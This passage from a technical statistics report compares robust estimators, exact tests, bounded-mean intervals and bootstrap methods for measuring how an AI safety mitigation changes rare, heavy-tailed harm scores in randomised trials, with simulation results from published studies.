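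The price is bias equal to the difference in what the cut-off removes:

winsorised effect − true effect = average excess above 10 in control − average excess above 10 with the mitigation.

In the main version, winsorising removes 57 points per million from the control arm and 28 from the mitigation arm, so it understates the benefit by 28 points. In Version B, it removes 523 points from the mitigation arm, nearly all from the created events. Each of those events adds only 10 points to the result, so the estimate is a fall of 113 when harm rises by 353.

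Wicker (2026), in *Winsorizing and trimming in RCTs*, generalises this formula and proves that the bias is zero if the treatment only shifts the distribution and each arm has its own percentile cut-offs. Winsorising therefore recovers the mean effect under the same assumption as the transformed difference-in-means, and harm scores violate that assumption.

*Towards Optimal Estimators for Randomized Control Trials* (2026) describes the 1st and 99th percentiles as typical cut-offs. For harm scores, both are zero, so clipping there would turn every event into a zero. A cut-off at severity 10 is at roughly the 99.9998th percentile. Clipping at the 99th percentile can also fail when extreme values are common. In a simulation in *Bayesian X-Learner* (2026), it gave an effect of about −2,000, with the wrong sign, when extreme outcomes made up 20% of the data.

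Cut-offs calculated from the data add noise. Wang and Burke (2019), in *Measuring Average Treatment Effect from Heavy-tailed Data*, modelled spending by eBay customers as a spike at zero, a middle section and a power-law tail. They simulated 500 trials with no true effect. When each arm had its own 99th-percentile cut-off, 79 trials were significant at the 10% level, compared with the 50 expected. With a shared cut-off, 46 were significant. A cut-off fixed in severity points before the trial avoids this problem.

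Wang and Burke choose the cut-off that minimises the mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance. They find that the best cut-off rises with the size of the trial and of the effect, so the analyst has to guess the effect in advance. In the main version, a cut-off of 10 is close to the best, with a typical error of 48 points compared with 136 for the difference in means.

However, mean squared error is a poor guide to a release decision. In Version B, the winsorised estimate is typically wrong by 468 points, compared with 720 for the difference in means. But it has the wrong sign in nearly every trial, while the difference in means has the wrong sign in a little under 60% of them.

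Larger trials make the problem worse because they shrink the standard error but not the bias. In the main version, the winsorised 95% interval covers the true mean effect about 88% of the time with two million users, but only about 68% of the time with eight million. The interval remains valid for the change in capped harm, but this is useful only if the developer wants to estimate that change.

The choice can matter a lot in real data. Chao, Hu and Huang (2026), in *Separate versus Pooled Winsorization in Difference-in-Differences*, re-analysed the effect of a US regulatory reform on complaints against investment advisers. This was an observational comparison of changes over time, not a randomised trial. Without winsorising, the estimated increase was 0.137 complaints per 100 representatives (p = 0.18). It fell to 0.055 (p = 0.03) with shared cut-offs at the 1st and 99th percentiles, and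 to 0.047 (p = 0.06) with separate cut-offs. Chao and colleagues note that the comparison doesn't show which estimate is closest to the truth.

Trimming drops extreme users. In the running example, removing the six highest scores from each arm discards 6% of control events but 12% of mitigation events, so it affects the arms differently even when severity is unchanged. In Version B, a created event would be among the six, so one ordinary event that would otherwise have been trimmed would stay in the average. *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (2025) reports that trimming six observations worked well in samples of 1,000 from very heavy-tailed distributions. Those distributions were symmetric, so large positive and negative values balanced out, whereas harm scores have extreme values on one side only.

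### Huber's estimator

Huber's estimator uses squared error for small deviations and absolute error for large ones:

loss(e) = e²/2 if |e| ≤ δ, and δ × (|e| − δ/2) otherwise.

A deviation larger than δ therefore affects the estimate only as much as a deviation of exactly δ. Because nearly all harm scores are zero, the estimate is very close to the average of min(Y, δ). With δ = 10, Huber's estimator gives almost the same result as winsorising at 10.

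Wang and Burke prefer Huber's method to winsorising, partly because it has a default threshold δ, which they give as 1.345 times the standard deviation of the outcome. This default gives strange results for harm scores. In a typical trial with no event above severity 100, the standard deviation is about 0.045, so δ is about 0.06. The mildest harm has severity 1, so every event exceeds δ and counts as 0.06, whatever its severity. The estimate is therefore 0.06 times the difference in event counts, a fall of about 3 points.

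If the mitigation arm also has one created event of severity 1,000, the standard deviation rises to about 0.71 and δ to about 0.95. Every event then counts 16 times as much, and the estimated fall grows from 3 to about 47 points, so a catastrophe caused by the mitigation makes the mitigation look more beneficial. Software that measures spread by the median absolute deviation has a different problem, because that measure is exactly zero here.

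### Estimators that aim at the mean

The bias of some robust estimators shrinks as the trial grows, so they converge to the mean. Median-of-means splits each arm into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages. It resists extreme events because one event affects only one block. But with 100 blocks in the running example, the average block has one event in the control arm and half an event in the mitigation arm. About 61% of mitigation blocks have no event, so their median is zero, which implies that the mitigation eliminates harm. The estimated fall of 134 is close to the true fall of 147 only by accident.

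Using fewer blocks reduces this bias. The standard guarantee for 95% confidence uses 24 blocks and requires a finite variance. For the control arm alone, it bounds the error at about 1,090 points per million users, compared with an average harm of 294 in that arm.

Catoni's estimator, published by Olivier Catoni in 2012, is more precise. For each arm, it finds the θ that solves

Σ ψ((Y − θ)/s) = 0, where ψ(x) = log(1 + x + x²/2) for positive x, and ψ(−x) = −ψ(x).

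Scores well below the scale s count almost in full, while the contribution of larger scores grows only logarithmically with their size. The recommended s increases with the square root of the number of users, so the bias approaches zero as the number of users grows, provided the variance is finite.

The main advantage of robust estimators is protection against rare, very large errors. Assuming only a finite variance, the best general guarantee for an ordinary average of the control arm is an error below about 3,500 points in 999 trials out of 1,000. For Catoni's estimator, tuned to the true variance, the guaranteed limit is about 430 points. The variance still limits the precision of a typical estimate, so the developer still needs a very large trial to measure the mean effect.

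*Berry-Esseen Bounds and Moderate Deviations for Catoni-Type Robust Estimation* (2026) points out that the estimator's bias is apparent when the distribution is asymmetric, and that its scale is hard to choose when the variance is unknown. Both problems arise here. For 95% confidence, the control arm's true variance implies a scale of about 41. An event of severity 1,000 then counts as 237, and the average estimate in Version B is −20. The mitigation arm's true variance in Version B implies a scale of about 262. With that scale in both arms, the same event counts as 653 and the average estimate is about +180. The sign of the result therefore depends on a variance that the developer can't estimate in the 61% of trials with no created event.

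Winsorising can have similar guarantees if the cut-off changes suitably with the size of the trial. Chao and colleagues prove one for separate cut-offs when the outcome is continuous and has finite variance. Harm scores don't meet the continuity condition because many are exactly zero.

### Ranks

Rank methods compare users only by order. If we draw one user at random from each arm, the control user has the higher score with probability about 0.0001, and the mitigation user with probability about 0.00005. In nearly all other pairs, both users score zero. The difference between the two probabilities is therefore almost exactly the difference in event rates, so a created event of severity 1,000 has almost the same effect on the result as one of severity 1.

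This makes rank methods a sensible choice for detecting whether harm has become rarer. The Hodges–Lehmann estimator, a rank-based estimate of effect size, is the median difference over all pairs. It is exactly zero here because more than 99.9% of the differences are zero.

### Methods that model the tail

Tail methods try to estimate extreme harms rather than limit their influence. An extremal quantile effect is the difference in harm between the arms at a quantile so high that few or no users in the trial exceed it. At the quantile that one user in ten million exceeds, the effect is −37 in the main version and +900 in Version B.

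Estimating it requires extrapolation. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Location-Invariant Estimator of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, describe the usual formula, which starts from a less extreme quantile:

severity exceeded by a share t ≈ severity exceeded by a share r × (r/t)^γ.

Here r is larger than t, and γ is one divided by the tail index. The Hill estimator calculates γ from the average log ratio between the worst severities and a threshold. The method requires the tail to approximately follow a power law, but not to have a finite variance.

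Suppose the control arm's ten worst events follow a power law, and the severity exceeded by ten users per million is 4.6. With the true γ of 0.667, the formula correctly gives 4.6 × 100^0.667 = 100 as the severity exceeded by one user in ten million. But an estimate of γ from ten events has a standard error of about 0.21. Across the resulting 95% interval for γ, the extrapolated severity ranges from about 15 to 670.

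A generalised Pareto fit models the amount by which harms exceed a threshold u:

chance that the excess is above y = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The shape ξ is one divided by the tail index for a power-law tail, and σ sets the scale. If ξ is below 1, the average severity above the threshold is u + σ/(1 − ξ), so the analyst can estimate the mean by combining an ordinary average below u with the fitted average above it. With u = 10, σ = 6.7 and ξ = 0.667, the fitted average above the threshold is 30. With an estimated ξ of 0.8 instead, it would be 43, and it grows without limit as ξ approaches 1.

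*Stop Suppressing the Tail* (Uehara, 2026) recommends at least 30 events above the threshold by default, and 100 for stable estimates. The trial has only about five events above severity 10. To keep 30 in each arm, the developer would have to lower the threshold to about 2.2 in the control arm and 1.4 in the mitigation arm. The fit would then describe ordinary harms and depend on the power law to predict extreme ones.

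Uehara's software returns no tail estimate if the data don't show a stable power-law pattern, as happened with the logarithms of a set of motor-insurance claims. A similar check would be useful for harm scores, but it wouldn't detect the problem in Version B, because the created events come from a different mechanism and don't follow the same power law as the others. If none occurs in the trial, the ordinary events fit the model well, and the extrapolated severity exceeded by one user in ten million is 63 instead of 1,000.

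### When a robust estimate is enough

If a mitigation prevents the same share of events at every severity, robust estimators are a good choice. In the running example, winsorising at 10 gives an effect of three standard errors, compared with about one for the difference in means. Winsorising would need about 1.6 million users for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, instead of 13.5 million.

Robust estimates also rank such mitigations more reliably. The true winsorised effect is the share of events prevented multiplied by the capped harm in the control arm, so it is always larger for the mitigation that prevents more events. Suppose one mitigation prevents half of all events and another prevents a quarter, and the developer gives each to a million users. By a rough calculation, winsorised averages rank the two correctly about 96% of the time, ordinary averages about 85%, and event counts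 about 99%.

Recording errors are another good reason to limit extreme values. If someone enters a severity of 4 as 400, the arm's total rises by 396 points per million users, more than twice the true effect. With a cut-off of 10, it rises by only 6. Wicker cites a study that dropped values above 10,000 Ghanaian cedi because they were probably currency errors. Wicker contrasts this with the common practice of choosing a percentile cut-off without knowing why the outliers occurred. If errors are equally likely in both arms and average out to zero, the ordinary difference in means is still unbiased, so the reason to winsorise is to reduce noise.

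A developer who has run many mitigation trials could test whether robust estimates are good enough. *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Experiments with Applications to Heavy-Tailed Response Data* proposes splitting each trial in two, applying an estimator to one part and comparing the result with the difference in means in the other. That difference is noisy but unbiased, so the noise averages out over a large collection of trials. An estimator could do well on this test on average and still fail for the one mitigation that creates extreme harm.

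### The argument for keeping the tail

Uehara argues that robust methods discard the most important information in high-stakes settings, because decisions there depend on the one-in-a-thousand loss rather than the average for typical cases. The argument concerns treatments that vary in dose, but it also applies to two-arm comparisons. It is strongest when a treatment affects extreme outcomes differently from ordinary ones. In the main version, events above severity 10 account for 30% of expected harm, and the mitigation halves these events along with the rest. In Version B, events above severity 10 account for 84% of expected harm in the mitigation arm, and winsorising hides nearly all of the increase.

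The mean harm effect already counts extreme harms at full weight, so this argument doesn't require replacing it with the effect at an extreme quantile. Two mitigations with the same effect at one extreme quantile can prevent very different amounts of harm. The argument is a reason not to base a release decision on a robust estimate alone. A developer can report the robust estimate next to the difference in means and investigate every event above the cut-off. With about five events above severity 10, reviewers could read each case, correct recording errors and look for signs that the mitigation contributed to the harm.

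## Theory: tests and intervals that do not rely on the normal approximation

Some tests and intervals are valid in a trial of any size, however heavy the tail. Exact tests can show that the mitigation affected someone, or that it made harm rarer. But no method can put limits on the mean harm effect unless the developer assumes something about how severe harm can be. Even with severity capped at 1,000, the best limits for the running example are about 30 times as large as the effect.

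### Why limits on the mean need an assumption

Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, studied tests of the mean for any class of distributions in which every distribution has a finite mean, every number is the mean of some distribution in the class, and every mixture of two distributions in the class is also in the class. If a test gives a false positive at most 5% of the time for every distribution in such a class, it also detects a real effect at most 5% of the time, however large the effect and the sample.

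The proof uses a tiny chance of an enormous value. Suppose severity has no cap, and the mitigation also gives each user a one-in-a-billion chance of harm of severity 1,000,000. That adds 1,000 points per million users, so an effect of −147 becomes +853. With a million users in the mitigation arm, 99.9% of trials contain no such event and look the same as trials without the extra risk. An interval that covers +853 in 95% of trials with the extra risk must therefore also contain +853 in at least 94.9% of trials without it. The same argument works for a severity of a billion, or any other number. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that, as a consequence, an interval that is valid for every distribution has infinite expected length.

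*Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) gives a version of the argument for outcomes that are almost always zero, such as harm scores. If each user has a 0.69-in-a-million chance of harm, half of all trials with a million users contain only zeros. A valid 95% interval must contain the true mean in at least 90% of those all-zero trials, since the other half can contribute at most 50 percentage points of coverage. But all-zero trials don't show how severe the harm would be, so the true mean could be any size.

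The theorem still applies if we assume finite variance, or even infinitely many finite moments, as Canay (2021) points out in *Uniformity of the t-Test*. The Wald interval's coverage tends to 95% for each distribution, but no single trial size is large enough to bring it close to 95% for all of them. Romano (2004) showed in *On Non-parametric Testing, the Uniform Behaviour of the t-test, and Related Problems* that most non-parametric models therefore include, for any number of users, some distribution with no effect for which the t-test almost always rejects the null hypothesis.

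A developer who still wants limits on the mean has to narrow the class of distributions. One option is to assume a common bound on a moment slightly above the second, relative to the variance. The t-test is then reliable in large enough trials, but the assumption can't be checked with 150 events. The other option is to assume a maximum severity. The data can't confirm that either, but the developer can set one by capping severity scores at 1,000. The cap is then a judgement about how much the worst harms should count, which people can debate openly.

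Lower limits are easier, because harm scores can't be negative. Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, prove that a likelihood-ratio test of whether the mean exceeds a chosen level m is valid at every sample size, with no assumption about the tail. Its p-value is

1 / max over t between 0 and 1 of Π [1 + t(Yᵢ/m − 1)],

where the product runs over all the users in one arm. If the true mean is at most m, the product has an expected value of at most 1 for any t fixed in advance, so a large product is evidence of a higher mean. Zhu and Duchi show that the p-value remains valid even though the analyst picks the best t after seeing the data.

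Suppose the developer won't release a mitigation if expected harm with it exceeds 294 points per million users. In Version B, a typical mitigation arm with one created event gives a p-value of about 0.38 for the hypothesis that expected harm is within this limit, and one with two created events gives about 0.04. So without an assumption about the worst case, a trial can show that a mitigation is too harmful, but not that it is safe enough. Limits on the difference between the arms also need this assumption, because they require an upper limit for one of the arms.

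### Randomisation tests

A developer can avoid the problem by testing a different hypothesis, that the mitigation has no effect on anyone. Statisticians call this the sharp null hypothesis. If it is true, every user would have had the same harm score in the other arm, so the developer knows what the data would have been under any other assignment. The test works as follows:

1. Calculate a statistic from the trial, such as the difference in means.
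2. Repeat the actual assignment procedure with fresh random numbers. Keep each user's harm score and baseline characteristics, and recalculate the statistic with the new arms.
3. Do this R times. The p-value is (1 + the number of repeats with a statistic at least as extreme) / (R + 1).

For permuted blocks, the developer reshuffles the slots within each block. For minimisation, the software has to process all users again in their original order, because each assignment depends on the earlier ones. Shuffling the arm labels would be wrong, since minimisation makes some assignments much more likely than others. In the earlier four-user sequence with λ = 0.8, the actual assignment had a probability of 26%, compared with 0.4% for putting all four users in the mitigation arm. If λ were 1, only two assignments would be possible (the actual one and the same one with the arms swapped), so a two-sided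 test could never reject the null hypothesis. Real trials have far more users and ties, but a rule with little randomness still weakens the test.

A randomisation test's p-value is valid however heavy the tail is, because the only randomness comes from the assignment procedure, which the developer knows. In the earlier example of four extreme users whom the mitigation doesn't affect, the Wald interval falsely excludes zero whenever all four land in the same arm. If nobody else is harmed, the randomisation test gives such a trial a p-value of 12.5%, so the test never rejects at the 5% level.

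Rejecting the sharp null shows that the mitigation affected someone, but not whether it did more good than harm. In Version B, the mitigation makes events rarer, so a randomisation test based on event counts nearly always rejects, even though expected harm more than doubles. Rejection would show a benefit if the developer could be certain that the mitigation never makes anyone worse off, but that certainty would have to come from outside the trial. The developer could turn the test into an interval by assuming that the mitigation changes every user's score by the same amount, but that assumption is even stronger than the shift assumption and makes no sense for harm scores.

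A common refinement is to use the studentised difference in means as the test statistic. In large trials, this usually makes the test valid for the weaker hypothesis that the mean effect is zero, even if some users benefit and others suffer. Chen and colleagues note that this result requires the studentised statistic to converge to a normal distribution, which generally doesn't happen when a few users dominate.

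Suppose that the mitigation halves ordinary events but also causes an expected 0.147 events of severity 1,000 per million users, which makes its mean effect zero. In 86% of trials, the mitigation causes none of these severe events, and repeating the assignment only rearranges the harm that did occur. By a rough calculation, the studentised test wrongly reports a benefit in about half of those trials.

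### Counting events

Under permuted blocks, a randomisation test on event counts is almost the same as treating each harmed user's arm as a fair coin toss. The running example has 150 harmed users, and in about four trials out of five no two of them share a block. In those trials, if the mitigation affects nobody, each harmed user was equally likely to be assigned to either arm, independently of the others, so the number in the mitigation arm follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 75 and a standard deviation of 6.1.

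With 100 events in the control arm and 50 in the mitigation arm,

z = (100 − 50) / √(100 + 50) = 4.1.

The exact two-sided p-value is about 0.00005, so the fall in frequency is clear, but the severity-weighted effect is only about 1.1 true standard errors. In a typical trial, a randomisation test on total severity gives a p-value of around 0.03. Both this test and the Wald interval look significant only because the extreme events are missing.

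The developer can also put exact limits on the change in frequency. If the mitigation multiplies the event rate by ρ and the arms are equal in size, each event falls in the mitigation arm with probability ρ/(1 + ρ). If 50 of 150 events fall in that arm, the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval for this probability is 25.9% to 41.5%. This gives a ρ between 0.35 and 0.71, or a fall in the event rate of between 29% and 65%. For the effect on the enrolled users alone, *Randomization Inference with Concentration Inequalities* (Freidling, 2026) describes a method by Li and Ding that inverts randomisation tests to get an exact interval for any yes-or-no outcome.

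A stratified count test adds up the evidence within strata. For each stratum, the developer takes the total number of events and multiplies it by the share of users who had the mitigation. This is the number expected in the mitigation arm if nothing changed. Then

z = Σ (observed − expected) / √[Σ total × share × (1 − share)].

Stratifying makes no difference to z in the running example, because the shares are all one half. It matters a lot in the earlier example where 80% of high-risk users and 50% of the others get the mitigation.

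| Stratum | Events with mitigation | Events in control | Expected with mitigation if no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 64 | 32 | 76.8 |
| Everyone else | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Both, ignoring strata | 74 | 52 | 64.9 |

A test that ignores strata gives z = +1.6, which suggests that the mitigation increases harm. The stratified test gives z = −3.7, which correctly suggests that it reduces harm. After minimisation, the binomial calculation is no longer exact because assignments depend on one another. The developer can still use the same statistic and get its p-value by re-running the minimisation algorithm.

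### Intervals for bounded harm

With severity capped at M, the developer can calculate an interval for the mean effect that has at least 95% coverage at every trial size. The oldest such intervals come from Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of possible scores. Freidling adapts it to trials that fix the number of users in each arm. With two equal arms and n users in total, the interval is approximately

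estimate ± 2M × √[log(2/α) / (2n)],

where α is 0.05 for a 95% interval. With M = 1,000 and two million users, that is ±1.9 million points per million users, against an effect of 147. Hoeffding's inequality has to allow for the possibility that half of all users suffer the worst possible harm, even though the data plainly show otherwise.

Empirical Bernstein intervals use the estimated variance as well as the range. For two large, equal arms, Freidling's 95% version simplifies to

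estimate ± [2.86 × estimated standard error + 17M/n].

The first term is 46% larger than the Wald interval's margin. The second allows for the possibility that the estimated variance is too small because the worst harms are missing from the data. In the running example, the first term is about 390 points per million users with the true standard error, and the second is about 8,500. The second term is inversely proportional to the number of users, but the trial would need about 160 million users for the whole margin to fall to 147 points. Freidling also derives intervals for stratified trials that fix the number of users in each arm of every stratum, but not for minimisation. All of these intervals are for the effect on the enrolled users only.

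A method that Norbert Gaffke proposed in 2005 gives a narrower interval for the mean of the wider pool. To get an upper limit for one arm, the analyst adds an imaginary user with the maximum severity, gives all the users random weights that sum to 1, and calculates the weighted average harm. Repeating this with new weights produces a distribution of averages, whose 97.5th percentile is the upper limit. The lower limit is the 2.5th percentile when the imaginary user has a score of zero instead. Gaffke conjectured that the underlying test was valid, and Vlassis and Thomas proved it in 2026.

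*A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (Ming, Ramdas and colleagues, 2026) shows that the width of Gaffke's interval approaches that of the Wald interval as the sample grows, so the finite-sample guarantee adds almost no width in large samples. If every score is 0 or 1, Gaffke's interval has the same limits as the Clopper–Pearson interval.

It is also convenient for severity grades. *Exact, narrow and fast* (Abraham, 2026) provides software for scores with a few known values, and tests nine kinds of interval on samples of up to 30 with possible scores of 0, ½ and 1. With samples of 30, Gaffke's interval had at least 95.4% coverage for all 3,321 distributions tested, while the Wald interval's coverage fell as low as 31%. Gaffke's interval was only 13% wider on average.

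When harms are rare, most of the interval's width comes from the imaginary user. A typical mitigation arm in the running example has 135 points of recorded harm and an upper limit of about 3,800. If we widen each arm's interval so that both hold at once 95% of the time, and then combine them, the limits on the effect are roughly ±4,500 points.

The guarantee holds only if users are independent and have the same expected harm. After stratified assignment or minimisation, a strict analysis would therefore calculate limits within each stratum and combine them. But this adds an imaginary user to every stratum, so the allowance for unseen harm grows roughly in proportion to the number of strata.

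Gaffke's test also improves on the one-sided test above, and this use doesn't require a maximum severity. Ming and colleagues prove that its p-value is never larger than the likelihood-ratio test's. In a Version B trial, switching to Gaffke's test lowers the p-value from 0.38 to about 0.15 with one created event, and from 0.04 to about 0.01 with two.

### What zero extreme events can rule out

The upper limits are so high because of the rule of three. If the expected number of severity-1,000 events among a million users is c, the probability of seeing none is e^(−c), which is 5% when c is 3. A trial with no such event therefore gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of about three on the expected number.

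Three events of severity 1,000 per million users would add 3,000 points per million, about 20 times the effect of 147. To limit the unseen class's possible contribution to 147 points, the mitigation arm would need about 20 million users with no such event among them. Comparing the extreme events in the two arms would take about 20 million users in each.

The required number is proportional to the maximum severity. With a cap of 1,000,000, it would be about 20 billion users, more than twice the world's population. A better interval can't avoid this, because even the exact limit for an arm with no observed harm allows for three events.

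Discovering a catastrophe takes fewer users than ruling one out. In Version B, six million users in the mitigation arm would give a 95% chance of at least one created event, which the developer could then investigate even if the interval for the mean effect were still very wide.

### A two-part analysis

A developer can report what the trial measured separately from what it couldn't see. The first part covers the frequency of events and the average harm with severity capped at a low value, such as 10, that the developer fixed in advance. The second part is a limit on extreme harm that did not appear in the data. A typical trial in the running example would give these results:

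| Result | Estimate | 95% limits | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event rate, as a ratio to control | 0.50 | 0.35 to 0.71 | Accurate event records |
| Change in harm capped at 10, per million users | −118 | −193 to −44 | Normal approximation |
| Harm from events above severity 100 with the mitigation, per million users | 0 | At most 3,000 | No severity above 1,000 |

The normal approximation is much more reliable for capped harm than for full harm, because no event can count for more than 10. The capped average also includes every user, which avoids selection bias. The developer would list the five or so events with severity between 10 and 100 individually, since the table includes only part of their harm.

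The 95% level applies to each row separately. For all three rows to hold together 95% of the time, the developer could use a 98.3% level for each, which would raise the limit in the last row from 3,000 to about 4,100.

The results support the claim that the mitigation makes harm rarer and reduces ordinary harm, but not that it reduces total harm. If the mitigation caused one event of severity 1,000 per 6.8 million users, the added harm would cancel the expected benefit of 147 points per million. Reviewers might think even that rate is implausible if the mitigation is a small change in wording, but they might not if it cuts off conversations during emergencies. The trial can't settle whether the true rate is below this break-even rate, so other evidence would have to show that it is.

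### The bootstrap

In the ordinary bootstrap, the analyst repeatedly resamples users from the trial data, with replacement, and recalculates the estimate each time. The standard deviation of these estimates serves as the standard error. This method needs no variance formula, and some versions also avoid the normal approximation. But drawing users independently ignores the dependence that covariate-adaptive assignment creates.

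Seya, Taguri and colleagues (2026), in *Covariate-adaptive randomization using historical data and bootstrap-based inference*, explain that earlier methods reassign treatment within each bootstrap sample, which makes intervals difficult to construct when the balancing covariates are continuous. Their method instead keeps each user's actual arm. At each draw, it calculates how likely the assignment rule would have been to put each user in that arm, given the users already drawn. Users whose arm would reduce the imbalance are then more likely to be drawn.

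Seya and colleagues found that this accurately measured the uncertainty in simulated trials of 20 to 500 people, but the simulated outcomes were normally distributed and the interval still uses a t-distribution. When harm is as rare as in the running example, reproducing the assignment rule would make almost no difference, because balance barely changes the variance.

The bootstrap has a bigger problem in the tail. The number of created events varies around a mean of 0.5 across repeated Version B trials, but the bootstrap uses the number in the observed trial as the mean.

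| Created events | Repeated trials | Bootstrap, none in the data | Bootstrap, one in the data | Bootstrap, two in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 100% | 37% | 14% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% | 37% | 27% |
| 2 | 8% | 0% | 18% | 27% |
| 3 or more | 1% | 0% | 8% | 32% |

None of the bootstrap columns matches the distribution across real trials. In the 61% of trials with no created event, every bootstrap sample also has none, and the interval is about as misleading as the Wald interval.

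When the variance is infinite, the ordinary bootstrap doesn't improve as the trial grows, because a few users still dominate and the bootstrap distribution still depends on which extreme cases happened to occur. With severity capped at 1,000, the ordinary bootstrap works, but only with billions of users.

Bootstrap samples much smaller than the trial can restore convergence in theory, because most of them omit the single worst case. But a sample a tenth the size of the trial would contain only about 15 events, and the analyst would still have to know how the error shrinks with the number of users, which depends on the tail index. No form of resampling can produce a kind of harm that didn't occur in the trial.

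## Simulations: what was tested and what was left out

In simulations, the transformed difference-in-means works well when outcomes are continuous, extreme values are equally likely in both directions and the treatment shifts the whole distribution by the same amount. Harm scores meet none of these conditions. In a simulation with real medical bills, where the last condition fails, the unstratified version's 95% interval contained the true mean effect only 1% of the time.

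### Symmetric errors and a constant shift

Li and colleagues simulated trials of 500 and 1,000 people. Each control outcome was a covariate effect, from one of three models (one linear and two non-linear), plus a random error. The errors were normal, Laplace or Cauchy, all symmetric around zero. The treatment effect was either 0 or 1 for everyone. They assigned people by coin toss, by stratified randomisation with four strata, or by minimisation with λ = 0.85, and repeated each combination 1,000 times.

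The table shows results for 1,000 people with the linear model, no treatment effect and stratified assignment.

| Errors | Estimator | Standard deviation of estimates | Average standard error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Difference in means | 0.071 | 0.069 | 94.5% |
| Normal | Stratified transformed | 0.078 | 0.081 | 96.5% |
| Laplace | Difference in means | 0.098 | 0.093 | 92.8% |
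| Laplace | Stratified transformed | 0.092 | 0.092 | 94.3% |
| Cauchy | Difference in means | 30.1 | 8.3 | 97.9% |
| Cauchy | Stratified transformed | 0.118 | 0.118 | 94.5% |

With Cauchy errors, the difference in means has 98% coverage because the extreme outcomes that shift the estimate also widen its interval. The interval extends about 16 on either side of the estimate on average, so it can't distinguish a treatment that adds 1 from one that subtracts 10. The transformed estimator's interval extends only 0.23 on either side.

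The standard deviation of 30 is unreliable. In the runs with a treatment effect of 1, the standard deviation was about 1,100, although adding 1 to every treated outcome can't change the spread of the estimates. The true standard deviation is infinite, so the simulated figure depends on the worst few of the 1,000 repetitions.

Across all 54 combinations with 1,000 people, the stratified transformed estimator's coverage ranged from 92.9% to 96.8%. Much of this range is noise, because a coverage of 95% estimated from 1,000 repetitions has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. Results were similar with 500 people and with a third of people treated. However, Li and colleagues chose some of the density estimator's truncation settings empirically, and suggest that small trials may need different smoothing settings for the estimate and its standard error.

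These simulations make stratification look more useful than it would be for rare harms. In the linear model with normal errors, strata explain about 32% of the variance in outcomes, compared with 0.008% in the running example.

### The cost when tails are thin

Athey and colleagues compared seven estimators on larger trials, with 10,000 people in each arm and no treatment effect. They drew 10,001 samples from each of three known distributions and from a set of 170,239 house sales in one North Carolina county. The table gives each estimator's standard deviation as a multiple of the theoretical minimum under the shift assumption.

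| Estimator | Normal | Laplace | Cauchy | House prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 1.01 | 1.43 | 6,357 | 1.92 |
| Difference in medians | 1.26 | 1.01 | 1.11 | 1.30 |
| Hodges–Lehmann | 1.03 | 1.17 | 1.28 | 1.17 |
| Adaptively trimmed mean | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.08 | 1.02 |
| Adaptively winsorised mean | 1.01 | 1.29 | 1.19 | 1.15 |
| Transformed difference-in-means | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.01 | 0.97 |
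| Weighted average of quantile effects | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.05 | 0.97 |

The minimum for house prices is an estimate, so a ratio can fall slightly below 1.

With normal outcomes and 20,000 people, the transformed estimator loses about 1% in precision. In Li and colleagues' trials of 1,000 people, its standard deviation was 10% higher than that of the difference in means, which is equivalent to losing about a sixth of the sample. The loss is larger in small trials because the density is harder to estimate.

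For house prices, the transformed estimator had a standard deviation of $941, compared with $1,871 for the difference in means. The difference in means would need about four times as many sales to match that precision. Both estimators had 95% coverage. House prices are skewed, so this test is more realistic than the ones with symmetric data, but it excludes sales above $1 million. The treatment also had no effect, so it shifted every quantile by zero and the shift assumption held exactly.

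Athey and colleagues then simulated a treatment that had no effect on some houses and a larger effect on the rest, keeping the average effect fixed. In large samples, the transformed estimator is unbiased for that average only if the effect is the same for every house. A mitigation that helps a few users and does nothing for the rest is an extreme case of unequal effects.

### Medical bills: precise estimates of the wrong quantity

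In their most realistic test, Athey and colleagues used insurance payments for 103,662 hospital admissions of men with pneumonia. Of these men, 5,507 had previously used alpha blockers, a type of drug that may improve outcomes in respiratory distress. The researchers treated users and non-users of the drug as the two arms of a trial and drew 1,000 samples, each with 200 users and 3,565 non-users. Because both arms came from real data, their distributions did not have to differ by a constant shift. The table compares each estimate with the true difference in mean payments.

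| Estimator | Average error | Standard deviation | Root mean squared error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | −$108 | $4,567 | $4,566 | 93% |
| Adaptively winsorised mean | +$2,816 | $1,384 | $3,138 | 52% |
| Adaptively trimmed mean | +$3,877 | $641 | $3,929 | 0% |
| Transformed difference-in-means | +$3,928 | $682 | $3,987 | 1% |

Athey and colleagues conclude that their estimators perform reasonably well here even though the model is wrong. This conclusion is defensible for root mean squared error, which is 13% lower for the transformed estimator than for the difference in means. But most of the transformed estimator's error is bias, which wouldn't shrink in a larger trial. The difference in means would have matched its accuracy with about a third more patients. The transformed interval may still be valid for the weighted average of quantile effects, which this comparison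 doesn't test.

Taking logarithms helped only partly. Coverage was 95% for the effect on log payments, but 78% after conversion back to dollars. The conversion assumes that the drug changes every payment by the same percentage.

### When a few people dominate

Chen and colleagues tested how coverage of the ordinary Wald interval depends on the tail index, the size of the arms and the pairing of each person's two potential outcomes. They first checked their limit formulas on populations of 20,000 people, with 100,000 random assignments each. When the population included four people with extreme outcomes that the treatment didn't affect, coverage was within about 0.1 percentage points of the prediction, both with equal arms and with 20% treated.

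Their main simulation used populations of 4,000 people. The errors had power-law tails, with a random sign that made extreme values equally likely in either direction. There were three pairings:

- **Additive:** each person has the same error in both arms.
- **Matched:** one error is between half and twice the other.
- **Independent:** the two errors are unrelated.

For each setting, the simulations generated 200 populations and randomised each one 1,000 times. The table gives the average coverage of the difference in means over the 200 populations, followed by the lowest coverage in any of them.

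| Tail index | Pairing | Equal arms: average, lowest | 20% treated: average, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Additive | 97.2%, 93.2% | 97.2%, 91.4% |
| 1.2 | Matched | 96.7%, 93.3% | 96.0%, 69.0% |
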